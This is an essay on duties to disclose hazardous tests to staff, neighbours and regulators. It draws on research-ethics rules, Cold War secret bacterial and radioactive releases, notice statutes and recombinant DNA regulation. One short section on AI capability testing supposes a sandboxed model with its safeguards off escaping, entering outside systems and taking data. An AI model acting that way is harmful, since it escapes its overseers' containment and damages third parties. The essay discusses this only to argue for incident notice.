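# Duties to disclose hazardous tests to staff, neighbours and regulators, from secret field trials to AI capability testing

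## What a disclosure duty is, and to whom a tester can owe one

A disclosure duty is an obligation to tell somebody about a dangerous test, or about harm the test has already done. In the United States, researchers must tell volunteers the risks of an experimental drug before giving it to them, and must accept a refusal. They usually owe no such explanation to the laboratory's neighbours, even when the experiment involves an infection that could spread to them. Disclosure duties exist in medicine, chemical safety law, the rules for pathogen laboratories and, more recently, laws on artificial intelligence. These duties developed separately and protect different people.

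A hazardous test is an experiment or evaluation that can harm people or property if it works as designed or escapes its limits. A bystander is a person or organisation that such a test can harm but that neither runs it nor has enrolled in it. Testers can owe disclosure to their staff, to neighbours and to regulators. Staff are closest to the hazard, and their claim rests mostly on employment. According to SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, employers are responsible for alerting employees to the occupational risks of research (*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, 2022). Neighbours have no contract with the tester and may not know the tester exists. Regulators bear none of the risk, but they may be able to inspect, order a halt, or warn people the tester cannot reach.

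### Consent, notice and publication

Arguments about secrecy in research often run together four kinds of disclosure.

| Kind | Who receives it | When | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Each person who may enrol in the test | Before that person takes part | Refuse, or agree and withdraw later |
| Advance notice | Staff, neighbours or a regulator | Before the test begins | Take precautions, ask questions, object; a regulator may have the power to stop the test |
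| Incident notice | Those whom the test affected, and often a regulator | After a test has gone wrong or affected them | Get treatment, repair damage, claim compensation; a regulator can investigate |
| Publication of results | Anyone who reads them | Usually well after the test | Check the findings and learn from them |

One kind of disclosure can be complete while the others are missing. At a 2021 workshop of the federal Office for Human Research Protections, *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*, Daniel Nelson, a former research-protection official at the Environmental Protection Agency, described a university that fits some dormitory rooms with plumbing for recycled greywater. The students in those rooms consent, receive compensation and know not to drink the water or brush their teeth with it. A friend who stays for the weekend knows none of this. A sign on the bathroom door would provide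 most of the missing information without requiring the friend's signature. If the water later made people ill, the friend would need a phone call rather than a journal article two years later.

Telling a regulator is also different from telling the person affected. US rules require institutions to report "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". In the text SACHRP quotes, these reports go to the review board, institutional officials, the head of the funding department or agency, and the federal protections office, but not to the "others" at risk.

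### Why review boards mostly do not look at bystanders

The main US rules on research ethics are the Common Rule, a federal policy that governs research on people when federal agencies conduct or support it. The Food and Drug Administration has parallel rules for trials of drugs and other products it regulates. The Common Rule defines a human subject, at 45 CFR 46.102, as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them. The definition also covers a living person if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify that person. Intervention includes changes to someone's surroundings as well as physical procedures.

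The words "about whom" exclude people who are exposed to a test but not studied. An investigator who releases a substance into a street has human subjects if the study includes blood samples from the residents, but not if it measures only the air, even though the residents breathe the same substance in both cases. At the OHRP workshop, Nelson gave a mild example in which scientists put air monitors on diesel tractors and collect no information about the drivers. Another speaker, the bioethicist Nir Eyal, gave the grave example of nuclear weapons tests that exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation, none of whom was a research subject or gave consent.

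When a study has human subjects, a committee called an institutional review board normally reviews it before it begins. The board asks whether the risks to subjects are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, whether the investigators choose subjects fairly, and whether they obtain informed consent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman went through these criteria clause by clause in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) and found their restriction to research subjects "unambiguous". The main exception covers the fetus in research on pregnant women.

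Under a further clause, boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, a post from an association of research-ethics professionals, discusses that clause alongside a 2017 study that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The clause concerns harm from the use of findings. The approval criteria also leave out harm to bystanders from the conduct of a test, such as an infection that escapes.

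In 2022, SACHRP recommended that boards take responsibility for people who may be exposed without knowing it and cannot protect themselves, provided the risk exceeds that of daily life. Boards would weigh how probable, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. They could arrange to inform bystanders, or decide that informing them was impracticable or would harm a subject. This was advice, and the law has not changed. The bioethicist Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, still describes US rules as setting no specific limit on risks to nonparticipants and not requiring their consent.

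Hausman agreed that bystanders need protection but thought review boards were the wrong bodies to provide it. His hardest case came from the University of Wisconsin, where doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the organ might have carried a new infection into the human population and done the public great harm. The board considered only the patient's risks, but did so after hearing that other parties had been alerted to the wider danger. Hausman defended that division of labour on the grounds that boards do not make policy, see only research on people, and have a duty to subjects that can conflict with a duty to outsiders. He also thought they would probably judge risks that bystanders had not accepted by standards written for risks that subjects accept. At the OHRP workshop fourteen years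 later he still doubted that boards would do the job well, but he asked what other institution could do it.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) offered an answer in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, after serving on a panel that advised the National Institutes of Health on a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Volunteers could have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes, and nobody knew for how long. "The problem is that no one is on the hook," Seema Shah, the lead author, said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. The group proposed that funding agencies screen studies for substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and for contentious risk combined with uncertain social value. A small outside panel would then review the flagged studies and publish its opinion.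 Publication would give the public some notice of a risky trial, but bystanders would not be notified individually.

### The case for telling bystanders

The simplest argument for disclosure is self-protection. Shah told the OHRP workshop that people cannot take precautions if they aren't given notice, and that this matters most when the risk is unusual. People who live with malaria every summer own bed nets, but those who have never been near a Zika outbreak have no reason to expect the virus and would not know what to do about it.

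Notice also lets people object. Hausman treated it as a basic requirement that those placed at risk have some voice in how society regulates research, which they can hardly use if they do not know what is happening. Compensation also depends on knowledge, because a family that never learns the source of an illness has nobody to claim against. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the Public Health Service's study at Tuskegee, which left infected men untreated. The payments came only after the study had become public, and SACHRP cites them as formal recognition that researchers' responsibilities extend beyond their subjects.

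Giving people notice does not guarantee that they will avoid harm. In some trials of HIV cures, researchers interrupt the drugs that keep participants from infecting others. Donn Colby, a physician who works on such trials, told the OHRP workshop about two participants who infected regular partners even though the researchers had already counselled those partners. Reducing the hazard is often the better protection. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that strictly isolating infected volunteers can bring the risk to outsiders near zero and so remove the need to seek the outsiders' consent, but that it places a considerable burden on the volunteers.

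Some writers would require the consent of everyone at risk, not just notice to them, but this is hard to defend. Steel points out that drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, and that giving everyone a veto can rule out every option. If going out slightly endangers a pedestrian and staying in slightly endangers the neighbour below, both could refuse. *Bystanders, risks, and consent (2019)* adds that a trial's expected benefits should affect how much risk bystanders may bear, and that participants have a special claim to be asked for consent because a trial risks harming them by using them.

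These are good objections to a veto, but they have little force against notice, because notice leaves the tester free to proceed. Steel also argues that researchers who obey the law of a legitimate democracy already have the community's permission, since citizens can change the law. That argument weakens as secrecy grows, because voters cannot ask for limits on a kind of test they have never heard of.

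Warning people may affect how much risk a tester can reasonably impose on them. The Zika panel's report, as quoted by Steel, wanted the risk to bystanders to be near zero, partly because bystanders generally could not know about the danger or protect themselves. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who served on the panel, later told the OHRP workshop that this standard gave bystanders more protection than subjects get when they enrol under a waiver of consent. She compared it with negligence law, where liability depends on whether someone behaved reasonably and, among other things, whether others could have avoided the harm by protecting themselves. On that approach, a tester who warns people has a better case for going ahead than one who doesn't, but the warning should count for very little if nobody can avoid the danger.

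### The reasons for silence

Governments cite security as a reason not to disclose tests. A military that tests its defences does not want an enemy to learn where they are weak, and officials reasoned this way when the US Navy released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950. The argument can justify keeping methods and results secret, and sometimes the test's existence too, for as long as the weakness lasts. It does not justify withholding everything from a health official who has a security clearance, or never telling residents that they were exposed, even after the danger to security has passed.

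Publicly announcing a hole that a test has found in a company's software can also help criminals exploit it. This risk is a reason to tell the company quickly, because it can fix the hole, and to tell everyone else afterwards.

Fear of public alarm is a weaker ground for withholding a warning. People misread risks, but clearer wording can help. Tamar Krishnamurti, who studies medical decisions, told the OHRP workshop about an online experiment on the instructions for home COVID-19 tests. In high-risk scenarios, clearer instructions led more people to say they would quarantine. The choices were hypothetical, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that testers should try writing better notices before concluding that the public can't cope with them. A short delay while officials prepare medical advice is reasonable, but permanent silence for fear of alarm mostly protects the tester.

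Warning people about a test can also spoil the result. Nelson described a professor who sent 200 leading restaurants a false complaint of food poisoning to see how their managers would respond. Staff could have lost their jobs because of the letters, but a warning would have ruined the study. That reason for secrecy ends when data collection does, and it never applied to a review board, which could have been told from the start.

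Two practical difficulties last longer. Testers may not be able to identify the people at risk, so a public notice may have to do. A notice can also harm the subject, for instance by revealing to a partner or an employer that the subject has HIV. Never telling a bystander seems defensible in a few cases, when the exposure is no worse than the risks of ordinary life or when a warning would do the subject more harm than it could spare the bystander. Details that would let others repeat the harm can also stay secret indefinitely, since people don't need them to get medical care. Someone other than the tester should decide in all of these cases, because saying nothing also spares the tester embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit.

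### Who stands near an AI test

In a dangerous-capability test, testers check whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They often switch off the model's safeguards and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems.

In an AI capability test, the staff are the developer's employees and contractors and any outside evaluators who run the test. The neighbours are the organisations whose computers the model could reach if the sandbox failed, and the people whose records those computers hold, who may be on another continent. The regulators are the public bodies that collect safety reports from AI developers, so far chiefly in California and the European Union. The Common Rule gives the neighbours almost no protection. An organisation is not a living individual, the test gathers information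 about software rather than people, and a private company that pays for its own tests generally falls outside the rule anyway.

AI testing also changes which kind of disclosure is most useful. A household downwind of a laboratory can shut its windows on the day of a test, but a company told only that some developer will test hacking skills this month learns very little, since a stray model could reach almost any organisation on the internet. Advance notice is therefore more useful to staff and regulators, who can raise concerns about the sandbox before the test starts. Neighbours most need fast notice of an incident, telling them which systems the model entered and what it took while they can still change the passwords.

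## Secret open-air tests and the first notice laws, 1949 to 1997

From 20 to 27 September 1950, a US Navy ship off San Francisco sprayed live bacteria into the air to drift over the city. The exercise, Operation Sea-Spray, was a mock attack to find out how vulnerable a large city would be to biological weapons. The Navy used *Serratia marcescens* and *Bacillus globigii* as simulants, which would spread through the air like a biological weapon but which the testers believed would not make anyone ill.

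Monitoring equipment at 43 points around the city detected the particles. The Army estimated from the readings that nearly all of San Francisco's 800,000 residents had inhaled at least 5,000 particles each. A similar dose of anthrax could have caused infection, so the city was vulnerable. There is no evidence that the Army alerted the health authorities beforehand, and residents did not learn of the test until the 1970s.

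### The infections at Stanford Hospital

From 11 October, doctors at Stanford Hospital saw eleven patients with *Serratia* infections of the urinary tract. The outbreak was so unusual that the doctors wrote it up for a medical journal. Ten patients recovered. The eleventh, Edward Nevin, who had recently had prostate surgery, died about three weeks later of an infected heart valve.

The link between the release and these infections is suggestive but weak. The timing fits, the species is the same, and the Stanford doctors considered such infections very rare. But no other hospital in the city reported a similar rise, which is hard to explain if nearly everyone had breathed in the bacteria. All eleven patients had fallen ill after medical procedures, which points to a source inside the hospital. The Navy's bacteria could have entered the building and spread on instruments, though nobody has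 shown that they did. Pneumonia cases in San Francisco also rose after the release, and doctors later wondered whether it had led to infections among people who injected drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. Nobody has established that the release caused any of these illnesses.

The question is still open partly because the test was secret. The Stanford doctors did not know that a ship had sprayed the same species over the city a few weeks earlier, so they had no reason to compare their strains with the Navy's or to ask other hospitals to look for cases. A confidential call to the city's health officer would have made both possible, with little risk to security.

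San Francisco was one of many test sites. Army officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1977 that the military had run 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, 80 of them with live bacteria and the rest with inert chemicals. In May 1965 testers released *Bacillus globigii* at Washington's National Airport and its Greyhound bus terminal. More than 130 exposed passengers travelled on to 39 cities within two weeks. In 1966 testers dropped light bulbs filled with bacteria onto the tracks of the New York subway.

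### Zinc cadmium sulfide and the Green Run

The Army also used a chemical tracer, zinc cadmium sulfide, a powder that glows under ultraviolet light, so testers could release it in one place and count the particles in another. In the 1950s the Army spread it over Minnesota and other Midwestern states, and particles turned up more than 1,000 miles away in New York State. The Army told city officials in Minneapolis and St Louis that it was testing smoke screens. That was arguably worse than saying nothing, because it left officials with no reason to ask what the tests were for. British military scientists released the same compound over parts of Britain in the 1950s and early 1960s. Between 1971 and 1975, American and British scientists sprayed *Serratia* and an anthrax simulant across south Dorset.

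Some cadmium compounds cause cancer when people inhale them, and Congress eventually asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to assess the danger. The council's 1997 report, *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests*, found no evidence that exposures at the levels in the tests could have made people ill, a finding the Army didn't have when it chose the powder. Few researchers had studied the toxicity of the compound itself, so the council relied on the known effects of cadmium and called for more research on what the particles do in the lungs.

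Early on 3 December 1949, testers at Hanford, the government's plutonium factory in Washington State, released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine from a tall smokestack, knowing it was dangerous. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting the gases that a Soviet plutonium plant would give off. Plant operators normally let spent fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the iodine decayed. For this test, known as the Green Run, they dissolved "green" fuel after 16 days and did not use the scrubbers that usually removed about 90 percent of the iodine. The fullest public account is the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential committee.

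The plan required weather that would keep the plume aloft and dilute it before it reached the ground. The weather did not turn out as forecast, but the release went ahead, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then considered permissible for permanent contamination. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but added that his safety staff would resist a repetition. He did not know that people, especially children, are exposed mainly through milk from cows that graze on contaminated pasture. Jack Healy, who decided to go ahead, later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

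ACHRE judged the health effects of the Green Run to be very small. The test released about 1 percent as much iodine as Hanford had emitted in its worst years, 1945 to 1947. It remained classified until 1986, when, according to ACHRE, the Department of Energy gave activists 19,000 pages of Hanford documents and reporters found the name Green Run in them. Later searches found several hundred secret releases of radioactive material at various sites between 1944 and the 1960s.

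By then many neighbours no longer believed what the government told them about risk. Tom Bailie, who farmed near Hanford, showed the committee a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid disease, cancer or handicapped children. Federally funded scientists were then studying people who had been exposed as children to iodine from Hanford. The committee doubted that reassuring results from even a careful study could convince people like him.

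### Why officials kept quiet

Officials mostly believed that the tests were safe. General Anthony McAuliffe, the Army's Chief Chemical Officer, approved *Serratia* for San Francisco on the recommendation of scientific and medical advisers, after he and a fellow officer had each evaluated its safety themselves. He also rejected a plan to use the same strain in the New York subway. These details come from *Mabel Nevin, et al., Plaintiffs-appellants, v. United States of America, Defendant-appellee* (1983), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the San Francisco test. McAuliffe evidently took some care, but everyone who checked his judgement worked inside the secret programme.

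Officials also feared that disclosure would help an enemy. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, prepared a pamphlet on radioactive waste. The Defense Department objected that describing how Hanford reduced contamination might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. ACHRE found it hard to dispute the need to keep the Green Run's purpose secret, because knowing American detection methods would have helped the Soviets evade them.

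Fear of public alarm appears at least as often in the documents. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army ran 65 tests of radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert. A briefing memorandum for President Truman described the risk as "negligible" but warned that the public might react badly if it learned of the tests "prematurely". Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel for the tests, worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would come across the site. He proposed a public announcement, perhaps because the programme would attract less attention if the Army announced it and played it down than if strangers discovered it. Officials refused, and refused again when the Army's Chemical Corps asked. ACHRE found no explicit argument in the available documents that public knowledge of the programme's outlines would harm national security.

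At Hanford this fear led security agents to deceive local farmers. In 1946 they took a biologist named Karl Herde around the farms and introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers he was testing an instrument for measuring the "health and vigor" of their animals, but he was measuring radioactive iodine in the animals' thyroids while the owners were looking elsewhere.

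ACHRE distinguished between keeping secret the existence of a risk, the purpose behind it and the technical means. The government hid the design of its atomic bombs and the purposes of many bomb tests, but it often still warned the public of a coming hazard. A warning that didn't mention the Soviet Union would have let people downwind of the Green Run stay indoors or change what they ate. A similar warning in San Francisco would have revealed more, because the test was of the method of attack itself, but it need not have disclosed the results.

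### Nevin v. United States

After the test became public, Edward Nevin's relatives sued the government for wrongful death under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees. They argued that the government had been negligent in carrying out the mock attack. The trial judge ruled against them, finding that the Army's bacteria had not caused Nevin's death and holding that the government was immune.

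The immunity comes from an exception in the Act for any "discretionary function or duty". The exception covers acts and failures to act, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", and is meant to let officials make policy without fear of lawsuits. On appeal the family conceded that the exception protected the choice of San Francisco as a site, but argued that it did not protect the choice of bacterium.

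Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. In the Ninth Circuit, immunity depended mainly on whether an official had acted at the planning level or the operational level. McAuliffe had final authority over every such test and had personally approved the strain. The majority held that he had to weigh national security, the need for secrecy, the risks of testing in a city and medical concerns. They did not think judges were equipped to reweigh those factors, and thought doing so would probably impair defence programmes.

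Judge Norris dissented. In his view, the decision to stage an attack on San Francisco was policy, but the choice of a safe bacterium was a medical and scientific judgement that courts review whenever a patient sues a doctor. He would have allowed the suit but ruled against the family, because the trial judge's finding on causation was not clearly wrong. The majority did not rule on causation. It vacated the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

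The appeal depended on the choice of strain, but a claim that the Army should have warned people would probably have failed too, because the majority left the need for secrecy to the general to weigh, along with other factors. The family conceded that the higher an official's rank, the more likely it was that he had weighed policy. On that reasoning, a secret test becomes harder to challenge as more senior people approve it. Norris's line between policy and execution seems better, because it would leave the military free to decide whether to run tests but hold it to ordinary standards of care when it carries them out.

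By the time of the ruling, however, Congress had passed a statute that ordered officials to give notice, removing their discretion over whether to do so.

### The limits of 1969 and the notice duty of 1977

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway shortly after an aircraft had sprayed the nerve agent VX over the range. Congress restricted such tests on 19 November 1969. The restriction, section 1512 in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2012), works through the budget. Nobody may spend federal funds on open-air testing of a lethal chemical or biological warfare agent within the United States until the following steps are complete:

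1. The Secretary of Defense determines that the test is necessary in the interests of national security.
2. The Secretary gives the particulars to the health secretary, who may direct the Surgeon General and other experts to review the hazards and recommend precautions.
3. The Secretary of Defense puts those precautions in place.
4. The Secretary notifies the presiding officers of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before the test begins.

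If the precautions would prevent the test, the President may override them by finding that national security requires it. The military must then proceed in the safest practicable manner, and the President must report the decision and the reasons to Congress as far in advance as practicable. The 30-day notice does not apply in that case. The President may also suspend these rules during a war declared by Congress or a national emergency declared by Congress or the President.

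State governors receive notice only when an agent will travel through their states, and people living beside the range receive none. In 1970 Congress added an early research exemption, which lifts the restrictions on transporting or disposing of "research quantities" of these agents but not those on testing them in the open air.

The 1969 law would probably not have applied to San Francisco, because the Navy had used simulants rather than weapons. After the Senate hearings of 1977, Congress passed a broader duty on 30 July of that year. Section 1520, as printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (1996), barred the Defense Department from testing "any chemical or biological agent" on civilian populations unless it first notified local civilian officials in the area and then waited 30 days from the date of notification. The duty extended to contractors and had no exception for national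 security. Congress enacted it separately from the 1969 rules, so the President's power to suspend those rules does not appear to have applied to it.

The same section covered experiments that tested such agents on human subjects. The department had to send a full account of each plan to the armed services committees of both houses within 30 days of final approval, and it could not begin the experiment until 30 days after they received it. At first the department also had to report to the committees by 1 October each year on the previous twelve months' experiments, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1982.

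The 1977 duty was valuable because it gave a month's warning to someone outside the military who could consult doctors or object. But local officials could not veto a test, and the section did not require them to tell residents or hospitals, so notifying a mayor who agreed to keep the test secret would have satisfied it. The section also did not specify which officials the military had to notify or what the notice had to contain.

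### The ban that replaced it

On 18 November 1997 Congress repealed section 1520 and put a prohibition in its place, 50 U.S.C. 1520a. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of human subjects*, the Secretary of Defense may not conduct, directly or by contract, any test of a chemical or biological agent on a civilian population, or any other testing of such agents on human subjects. The prohibition does not apply to tests for the following purposes:

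- a peaceful purpose related to a medical, therapeutic, pharmaceutical, agricultural, industrial or research activity
- a purpose directly related to protection against toxic chemicals or biological weapons and agents
- a law enforcement purpose, including riot control

A test within an exception may go ahead only if each human subject has given informed consent in advance. The department must still report its plans to the two armed services committees within 30 days of final approval, and then wait 30 days after they receive the report before testing. It no longer has to notify local civilian officials.

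These exceptions are wide. The Navy could have described its mock attack on San Francisco as directly related to protection against biological weapons, and "research activity" covers a great deal. The law's protection therefore depends largely on who counts as a human subject, which section 1520a does not define. If all 800,000 residents count, the consent requirement makes a repeat of the 1950 test impossible. But if they are treated as bystanders, because the instruments measure the air rather than the people, the requirement protects none of them and no local official has to be told. The wording favours counting them as subjects, because Congress followed its ban on tests on a civilian population with a ban on "any other" testing on human subjects, which implies that exposed civilians are subjects too. It would still have been safer to keep the requirement to notify local officials.

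The definition of a biological agent leaves another gap. It covers microorganisms and other infectious substances that can cause disease, spoil food, water or materials, or harm the environment. *Serratia* clearly qualifies now, but a tester who sincerely believed an organism was harmless, as the Navy did in 1950, could still conclude that the law did not apply.

In October 1998 Congress extended the prohibition beyond the Defense Department. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition* (1998) bars every officer and employee of the United States from testing chemical or biological agents on a civilian population or human subjects. It exempts purposes not prohibited by the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning chemical weapons.

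### What the 1995 committee wanted for secret releases

None of these statutes dealt with radioactive releases like the Green Run. In 1995, ACHRE gave "a qualified yes" to the question of whether something similar could happen again. Environmental law applied to secret programmes, but the government could invoke national security to limit or avoid the public review that law relies on. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), agencies were often responsible for their own oversight, and the public could not see environmental impact statements for classified projects.

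The committee accepted that a secret release might occasionally be justified. It wanted a strong presumption in favour of disclosure, timely public notice, and records good enough to show the affected people later that somebody had protected their interests. Where security kept an impact statement secret, it wanted another form of scrutiny to replace public scrutiny. The GAO's *Health and Safety* (1996), testimony from the investigative arm of Congress, describes the committee's proposals for a new independent body to oversee the environmental effects of classified research and a larger supervisory role for the Environmental Protection Agency.

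*Building Public Trust*, the Clinton administration's official response of 1997, reported that the government had adopted most of the committee's recommendations and had not accepted a few. One prominent change was in access to historical documents, in which the administration reported investing heavily. Such access helps people establish what happened to them decades ago, but it cannot give them advance notice of a new open-air release.

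GAO found in 1996 that the Environmental Protection Agency was taking steps to improve its enforcement at classified federal sites. The President could still exempt an agency from environmental requirements for national security reasons, but GAO found only two cases of this. It acknowledged that the President might have granted other exemptions in secret, although the officials it asked, including one at the National Security Council, generally knew of none.

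## Gene splicing, chemical right-to-know laws and the research exemption, 1974 to 1990

The biologists who first spliced genes publicised the dangers of their work, which the Army had not done with its tests over American cities. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, reports that the cancer researcher Robert Pollack "had a fit" when he heard. Pollack warned Berg that an escaped virus might expose people to tumour-causing DNA, and Berg eventually postponed the experiment.

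In 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists published an open letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked colleagues everywhere to hold off from recombinant work with toxic or highly infectious organisms until there were guidelines for containing it. An international meeting of scientists drew up such guidelines in 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some participants wanted no guidelines, but according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, they lost to colleagues who thought the dangers demanded restrictions, or at least preferred rules written by scientists to rules imposed from outside. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first met the day after the meeting, and NIH published its Guidelines in 1976.

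Anyone who read the journals could learn about the general danger, but nobody had to tell a town that a laboratory was about to start work there.

### Cambridge, 1976 and 1977

Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for recombinant experiments that needed extra containment. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned of the plan from a newspaper in June 1976 and was outraged, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. He chaired a packed hearing on 23 June, where he asked the scientists whether researchers ever used poor judgement or had accidents.

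Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium. At a second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It covered experiments that NIH classed as P3 or P4, the two highest of its four levels of physical containment. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

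The council also asked for a board to review the research. Some people wanted to seat proponents, opponents and neutral citizens together, but Cambridge's city manager wrote in August 1976 that he had rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism. The board of nine Cambridge citizens recommended letting the research continue under conditions stricter than NIH's, and the council agreed by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that even Vellucci voted in favour. This is only one case, but it counts against the fear that people who learn of a dangerous experiment next door will forbid it.

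The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on every recombinant experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It also added several local duties:

- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include a community representative with no ties to the institution, and the city's Health Policy Board was to approve the choice.
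- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff and try in good faith to detect whether experimental organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, including their intestines.
- If a worker had an unusual illness, the city's health commissioner had to receive a detailed report of the investigation.
- A new city committee reviewed every proposal, visited laboratories, and set up a way for people inside the institutions to report violations.

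Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the facility. The city banned any experiment that NIH considered too hazardous even for P3 containment with weakened host organisms.

Residents still received no individual notice of experiments. They did have a representative on the committee and a health commissioner who would hear about a suspicious illness, which San Francisco had lacked in 1950. The commissioner could also shut a laboratory. The federal notice law passed five months later gave local officials no such power over military tests.

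By the time the council extended the rules in April 1981, the debate had shifted to companies, which the federal rules largely left to regulate themselves. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councillor Sandra Graham, who said that private industry could not be left to regulate itself.

### The NIH Guidelines and whom they bind

An institution that receives NIH money for any recombinant research must follow the Guidelines in all its recombinant research, including projects NIH does not fund. If it doesn't, NIH can withhold funding for its recombinant research. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still describes compliance as mandatory for institutions that receive this funding.

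Companies without NIH money could ignore the Guidelines. According to Pendorf, they complied in the early 1980s because compliance would help them if they were sued and might dissuade other towns from passing stricter rules. In 1981 NIH's advisory committee proposed making the Guidelines voluntary for everybody. Scientists themselves objected, some because they expected the public to lose trust or local governments to step in. Cambridge's ordinance thus helped keep the federal rules in force well beyond the city.

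Most of the disclosure happens through the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews each institution's recombinant work. The Guidelines now require the committee to have at least five members, including at least two who have no other connection with the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. These outside members hear about risky work before it starts, but that does little for neighbours who don't know them.

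The Guidelines also require institutions to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. If a spill at the second containment level or above clearly exposes somebody to a modified organism, the laboratory must tell its committee and NIH immediately. NIH could then investigate or warn other laboratories, but the Guidelines do not entitle neighbours to notice. The system depends on laboratories reporting their own accidents, and some later failed to report infections.

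Members of the public can ask for the minutes of institutional biosafety committee meetings. For decades institutions had considerable freedom over what those minutes contained, as NIH's Amy Patterson acknowledged in a memorandum to the committees, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004). New York Medical College (2021), for example, released minutes on request after removing private and proprietary information. But residents won't know to ask unless they already suspect that something is going on.

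In 2025, NIH began requiring institutions to post the approved minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held since 1 June of that year, and it now publishes the names of all committee members, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). The minutes may still contain permitted redactions. Institutions post them only after approving them, so residents may read about an experiment after it has begun.

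### The frost bacteria and environmental review

The 1976 Guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. In 1978 NIH gave its director the power to waive the ban, and by 1983 he had approved three releases. The first experiment ready to go ahead came from Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley.

Some common bacteria on plants make a protein that helps ice crystals form, so the plants freeze at temperatures they could otherwise survive. Frost was costing American farmers between $1 billion and $3 billion a year. Lindow deleted the gene for the protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria on a field of potatoes, where they would take up the space and food that the ordinary bacteria needed.

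Opponents drew on Lindow's own papers to argue that the ordinary bacteria may help control insect pests that cannot tolerate frost, help hardy plants survive the cold, and contribute to rainfall by seeding ice in the atmosphere. These effects could change if the altered strain widely displaced the ordinary bacteria. NIH and the university replied that the altered strain had failed to outcompete the natural one in laboratory chambers. Pendorf thought the experiment itself was probably harmless, but pointed out that if the strain sold well, farmers could spread it across an entire agricultural belt, whether or not it could spread on its own.

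In September 1983 environmental groups led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The Act requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that will significantly affect the environment. An agency that thinks the effects will be insignificant usually has to support that finding in a shorter public document, an environmental assessment. NIH had written an impact statement for its Guidelines in 1977, but it did not consider releases because they were still forbidden.

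Judge John Sirica halted the experiment in May 1984 and barred NIH from approving any others like it. In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit upheld the halt but struck out the wider ban as too broad. Its decision, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, rests on the principles that agencies must consider environmental effects and that the public has a right to examine how they did so. The judges kept the experiment on hold until NIH completed a proper assessment because the agency had not looked carefully enough at the environmental effects, though they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

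This was advance notice that a court could enforce, which the Guidelines did not provide. NIH's advisory committee had discussed the proposal in an open meeting, but it did not have to produce a document that outsiders could challenge in court. An assessment is published for a general audience, however, and nobody had to deliver it to the people living beside the potato field.

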